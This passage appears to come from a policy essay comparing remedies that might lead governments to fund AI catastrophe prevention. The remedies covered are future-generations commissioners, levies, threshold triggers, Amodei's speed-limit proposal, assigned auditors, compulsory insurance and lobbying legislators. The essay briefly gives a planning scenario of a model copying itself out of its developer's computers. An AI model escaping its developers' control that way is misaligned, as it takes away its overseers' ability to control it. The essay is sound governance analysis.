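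Bills introduced in early December go further than the summer ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. That addresses loss of control directly, unlike a rule about network security. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and only one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

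Five months is too soon to conclude that the shock failed, because the Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told Defense One (2026) in August that Congress was running out of time to act and that he hoped for progress by the end of the year. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

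## What would make governments invest more, and what is the evidence for each remedy?

Several remedies could lead governments to invest more in preventing an AI catastrophe, but most deal with only one obstacle. For example, a levy on developers can protect a testing centre from budget cuts but still leave ministers unsure what the test results mean. The best evidence is for outside audits in which the company doesn't choose its auditor. Commissioners for future generations are better known, but there is less evidence that they work.

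### Officials who speak for future generations

Future people can't vote, so several countries have appointed someone to argue for them. The Welsh Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* makes public bodies consider the long-term effects of what they do. It also created a commissioner to "act as a guardian for the interests of future generations". The commissioner can review a public body's work and recommend changes. The body has to publish a reply, but it can refuse to make the changes if it gives a good reason.

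In 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected a motorway around Newport that the commissioner had opposed and that would have cost well over £1 billion. He cited the cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much the Act contributed. That same year campaigners tried to use the Act to challenge a school closure in court. The judge refused, describing the Act's duty as deliberately vague and aspirational.

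A Senedd committee reviewed the Act's first ten years in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee found that public bodies had put the Act into practice too slowly and with mixed results. It also found that they still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking, which the Act was supposed to change, and that the Act gave no one enough power to hold them to account. Cwmbran Life, a local news site, reported that the committee heard evidence that the Act "lacks teeth" and has a laughable budget. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, feared the Act could become a box-ticking exercise.

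Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, with 17 members from across the parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on a long-term subject, and the committee writes a response. This gives some politicians time to think about distant problems, but the committee rarely handles bills and controls no money, so any effect on policy is difficult to trace. *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, proposes new ways for the Welsh parliament to examine long-term issues. It also notes that the Scottish Parliament is replacing its Futures Forum, a separate company, with an in-house service.

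Israel gave its commissioner more influence over legislation. From 2001 Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, could examine bills and demand information from the government. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which in practice let him delay a bill. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and the interference. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and repealed the law in 2010. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008, but within four years the post had become that of a deputy ombudsman with weaker powers.

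These few cases suggest that ministers have a reason to abolish a commissioner's office if it can obstruct them, and can easily ignore it if it can't. Boston prefers commitment devices, which make it harder for a later government to drop a long-term goal, though he doesn't think any single reform is enough. One example is Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which requires governments to set limits on emissions about twelve years ahead and an independent committee to report each year on whether they are keeping to them. Britain met its first three limits, helped by the decline of coal power and a recession. But in 2025 the leader of the Conservatives, whose party had voted for the Act, promised to repeal it.

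*Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), by the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposes research bodies inside government, statements of how each bill would affect posterity, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to represent future people and, in the long run, a legislative chamber with the same task. No country has tried such a chamber. The nearest evidence comes from a Japanese laboratory game, reported by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in *Negotiating with the future* (2017), in which groups of three chose between more money for themselves and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. About 28 per cent of ordinary groups chose the sustainable option, compared with about 60 per cent of groups in which one member had to speak for the later groups. However, the players were dividing small sums and did not have to face an election.

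The larger problem for AI is that these offices address the wrong obstacle. They represent people who will live long after today's voters. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, the people at risk can already vote, and officials hold back because they are unsure whether the danger is real. An institution that needs ten years to change how public officials think would also be too late if the shorter forecasts are right.

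### Money that outlasts a budget year

A testing centre that has to ask for its money every year can't promise specialists long-term jobs. Governments could instead provide several years' money at once. In 2004 Congress put $5.6 billion into Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies had been reluctant to develop products that only a government would buy, and the fund showed them that the government could pay. The government used it to buy smallpox vaccine and anthrax treatments for the national stockpile. But it cancelled the first big contract, $877 million for a new anthrax vaccine, after two years because the supplier missed a deadline. Congress also moved some of the money to other programmes before the ten years ended.

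A president can't abolish an office or change its purpose by executive order if its mandate is set in law. In 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed such a mandate for CAISI in their draft Great American AI Act. The draft also included a budget of $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Congress would still have to provide that money, as it would the $20 million in the narrower bill that a House committee approved, so the mandate would protect CAISI's existence better than its budget.

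A levy can protect the budget too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, and fees supply almost half the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before drug companies began paying these fees in 1992, the FDA typically took about two years to decide on a new drug. The money let it hire hundreds of reviewers, and by the end of the decade decisions took about one year. Finland uses a levy to prepare for emergencies. A small charge on fuel and electricity goes into a fund outside the state budget that pays for stockpiles. In March 2020, when many countries were short of face masks, Finland could draw on its stockpile, although many of the masks were years old.

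A levy on AI developers could be small. If the largest ones earned a combined $100 billion a year, a 0.1 per cent charge would raise the $100 million that Obernolte wanted for CAISI. The same rate would cost a start-up with $10 million in sales only $10,000. Members of Congress have already proposed heavier taxes on AI, but for other purposes. Transformer reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take half the stock of major AI companies for a sovereign wealth fund, and that Senator Ron Wyden's levy would pay for programmes for displaced workers.

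Fees can also distort a regulator's work. Drug companies negotiate with the FDA every five years over fees and the review deadlines attached to them. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI testing centre could have the same problem if developers paid for a quick answer, so charging them the same amount however long a test took would be safer.

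Legislators can also undo the protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, draws its money from the central bank so that Congress doesn't have to vote on it each year, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. US agencies funded by fees also usually need Congress's permission to spend the money, which is why the FDA has had to stop accepting some new applications during shutdowns. A levy therefore makes funding steadier but doesn't make it safe from a hostile government.

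### Rules that take effect when a threshold is met

People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive can still agree on what should happen when it does. Suppose a law requires $1 billion of extra security once a model passes a specified test. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, someone who expects that in 2028 would value the cost at about $943 million today, while someone who expects it in 2045 would value it at $570 million. The later someone expects a model to pass, the lower the cost they would be agreeing to, and someone who thinks no model ever will would expect no cost.

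Leading developers already make such commitments. Their published policies list abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, that would require them to add safeguards or hold a model back. But each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This makes commercial sense, but it means a careless developer can lead others to weaken their precautions.

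Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a registry of response plans. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but doesn't improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, power companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and how much they would spend. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two companies each relying on the other to disconnect a system. Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts, and those that broke their promises might forfeit a bond. The registry's cost would be modest, but it would mainly improve the response to a failure and do little to prevent one.

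No government has tried triggers for AI, and experience with them in other fields is mixed. Since 1970 American law has automatically lengthened unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. This gets money to people without a new vote, but in most recessions Congress has decided the automatic help was too little and added more.

The World Bank had a worse experience. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the buyers would lose money and poor countries would receive it. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. Covid-19 met the conditions in the spring of 2020, and the bonds paid out about $196 million, but by then the disease had reached almost every country.

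A threshold set too low also causes problems. Suppose developers release 40 models a year, two of them dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about half the alarms will be false. Each false alarm costs a company money and gives it an argument for weakening the rule. Lawmakers could reduce the damage by having the first alarm trigger a second, more careful test instead of an immediate ban.

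### Amodei's plan and the charge of favouring incumbents

The most detailed proposal from a developer also relies partly on a trigger. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei lists five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and can see roughly what its employees see. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next. The wait starts when such a model exists, so nobody has to agree beforehand on the year that will happen. VandeHei and Allen add that the government could block training or releases.

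Anthropic is trying a weaker version on itself. It has promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and finds it hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

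Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of models once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. These figures overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. The longer wait could still be useful, but only if evaluators spent it examining the new model and someone had the power to act on what they found.

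David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is stronger against the plan's risk assessments and audits than against its speed limit. His point about fixed costs applies to the assessments and audits, which he also thinks would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. The speed limit would apply only to a company that had just built one of the strongest models in the world. Lawmakers could therefore keep the speed limit and exempt small developers from most of the paperwork, as long as the exemption depended on what a model can do as well as on the size of the company.

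Investors didn't seem to think the plan would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Investors may have thought the rules favoured incumbents, but they may also have feared something stricter or doubted that Congress would pass anything. The share price had already been volatile for days.

Two other parts of the plan would be costly for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would more likely ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits for anyone who followed it. Mowshowitz supports both of Amodei's positions, although he considers Anthropic's own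 safety practices far from sufficient.

### Disclosure, incident reports and outside tests

Officials can't respond to results they never see, and compulsory disclosure is the cheapest remedy. There is decent evidence that it changes what companies do. In 1986 Congress made American factories report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade or so. Some of that came from other regulations and from changes in how companies estimated their emissions, but managers also wanted to get their factories off the lists they had seen in local newspapers, where they ranked near the top. Because the law worked mainly on companies, it is weaker evidence that disclosure persuades a government to spend more.

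Incident reporting works best when people don't fear punishment for it. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. People have filed more than two million reports. Flying became much safer over the same period for many reasons, so nobody can say how many lives the reports saved. In AI, one company's report could prompt others to look for the same fault. Anthropic found its own 2026 break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one.

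Disclosure doesn't help much if the company decides what to measure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and asks governments to do more. One option is to send in outsiders, and a proper experiment has tested this.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory usually chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied 473 of these factories for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, but 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were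 about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories then polluted less.

This result is directly relevant to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House, under which the companies hire their own auditors. An AI auditor who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. The danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, so even honest auditors might get it wrong. But it would cost little to have CAISI assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

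The draft Great American AI Act would do part of this. Transformer reports that CAISI would license independent auditors and each frontier developer would have to retain one. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had followed its own policy. The draft did not require companies to follow their auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July members of both parties introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, covering audits and transparency reports.

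The original draft included a large political concession, since it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Its supporters argued that Congress would at least begin to build the federal offices that AI will require, and that waiting for a better bill would waste time. Many safety groups still opposed it. Companies accept testing more readily than a veto. OpenAI's own proposal, also described by Transformer, would give officials better evidence by making CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models compulsory, but it would not give CAISI the power to "approve or block deployments".

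### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns a possible future disaster into a bill that a company has to pay this year. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their own expected loss is $10 million. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $25 million but the owners' expected loss by only $5 million, so they won't buy it. If the law made the company insure against the full $50 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the measure would cut the premium by $25 million and save the company $5 million a year after paying for the measure.

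Insurance premiums encourage a company to take a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether it has done so. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore treats the effect of insurance as a balance between moral hazard and the insurer's efforts to reduce losses, such as inspecting the company, setting conditions or paying for safety research. Some insurers have done all of these things in the past, but others have underpriced the risk to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

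Cristian Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good for frontier AI but probably won't unless governments intervene. He wants an insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not everyday losses. Ideally, he argues, the major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer. Each would then pay when another caused a disaster, which would give them a reason to watch one another. He would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since it would only be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

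Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In 1957 American insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base a price on. They offered $60 million of cover per reactor, an enormous sum at the time, and Congress added a government guarantee of $500 million. The industry now covers itself for about $16 billion, mostly because every reactor's owner has promised to contribute after a serious accident anywhere in the country. So insurance can begin while a risk is still speculative, if the state takes the largest losses at first. Whether the insurance made reactors safer is much less certain, because government inspectors also supervised them.

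Insurance cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, so it can reduce that risk only indirectly, when the precautions that prevent a $50 billion accident also make a larger one less likely. Better computer security would probably do both, but insurers might never lower premiums for research on controlling AI systems far more capable than today's.

### Persuading legislators

All these remedies need approval from a legislature, or at least from a minister. Voters care more about preparing for disasters than legislators think, which suggests that telling legislators so could help.

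Two experiments tested this approach on other subjects, with opposite results. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters before a 2008 legislative vote on how to use a budget surplus. They sent the results for each district to a randomly chosen half of the state's lower house, and those members voted more in line with opinion in their districts than the others did. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' views on a website. Only 11 per cent did so, and those who looked were no better at judging local opinion afterwards.

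The difference may be that the New Mexico members received one relevant number just before a vote, while the others had to look for information they had no immediate use for. If so, a campaigner should wait until a bill on AI testing is close to a vote and then give each member a poll of their own district, since a national poll sent months earlier would probably go unread.

Direct briefings are harder to judge because most of the evidence comes from the people who give them. ControlAI, a small British campaign group, said in December 2025 that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Politicians who have publicly backed such rules may find it harder to oppose a bill later, but the government has still not introduced one. Members who agree to meet campaigners may also have been sympathetic already. A group could measure its effect by briefing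 a randomly chosen half of a list of legislators and comparing what both halves did over the next year.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends making better arguments for AI safety, but also looking for policies that serve goals the government already has. A ministry that cares about growth might fund AI for developing vaccines, which would also help against engineered pathogens. One that cares about security might pay for closer monitoring of what new models can do. She insists that the benefit to the government's existing goal must be genuine. Campaigners who disguise a safety policy as something else risk losing the trust of the officials they need.

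She also suggests drafting rules that have no chance today, so that they are ready when a shock makes them politically possible. This fits what political scientists have found about policy windows, and it costs little, since a few lawyers and engineers can write a bill in a year. But bills were ready when the break-ins of 2026 became public, and none passed that year. Drafts also go out of date, as the thresholds for training computation have, so someone has to keep funding revisions while political interest is low.

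### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner or committee for future generations | Future people have no vote | Weak: Wales's committee found slow, mixed progress, and Israel abolished its office |
| Assemblies that represent future people | Future people have no vote | Weak: laboratory games with small sums |
| Multi-year funds | Yearly budgets | Moderate: BioShield bought medicines, but Congress diverted some of the money |
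| Levy on developers | Yearly budgets and competition with other spending | Strong that fees can sustain a regulator; disputed evidence that deadlines tied to them harm safety |
| Rules with thresholds | Disagreement about dates | Mixed: some triggers work, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid late |
| Amodei's speed limit | Competition between developers | None yet: one company has begun a 14-day version |
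| Compulsory disclosure and incident reports | Lack of information | Moderate: reported toxic releases fell, for several reasons |
| Audits by assigned outsiders | Companies influence their auditors | Strong for pollution, from a randomised experiment; untested for AI |
| Compulsory insurance | Companies bear little of the harm | Mixed: insurers have reduced losses in some industries and not in others |
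| Telling legislators what voters want | Politicians misjudge voters | Mixed: one experiment changed votes and another changed nothing |
| Briefing legislators | Politicians know little about the risk | Weak: mostly campaigners' own claims |
| Drafting bills before a crisis | Policy windows close quickly | Moderate from past disasters; no federal AI law so far |
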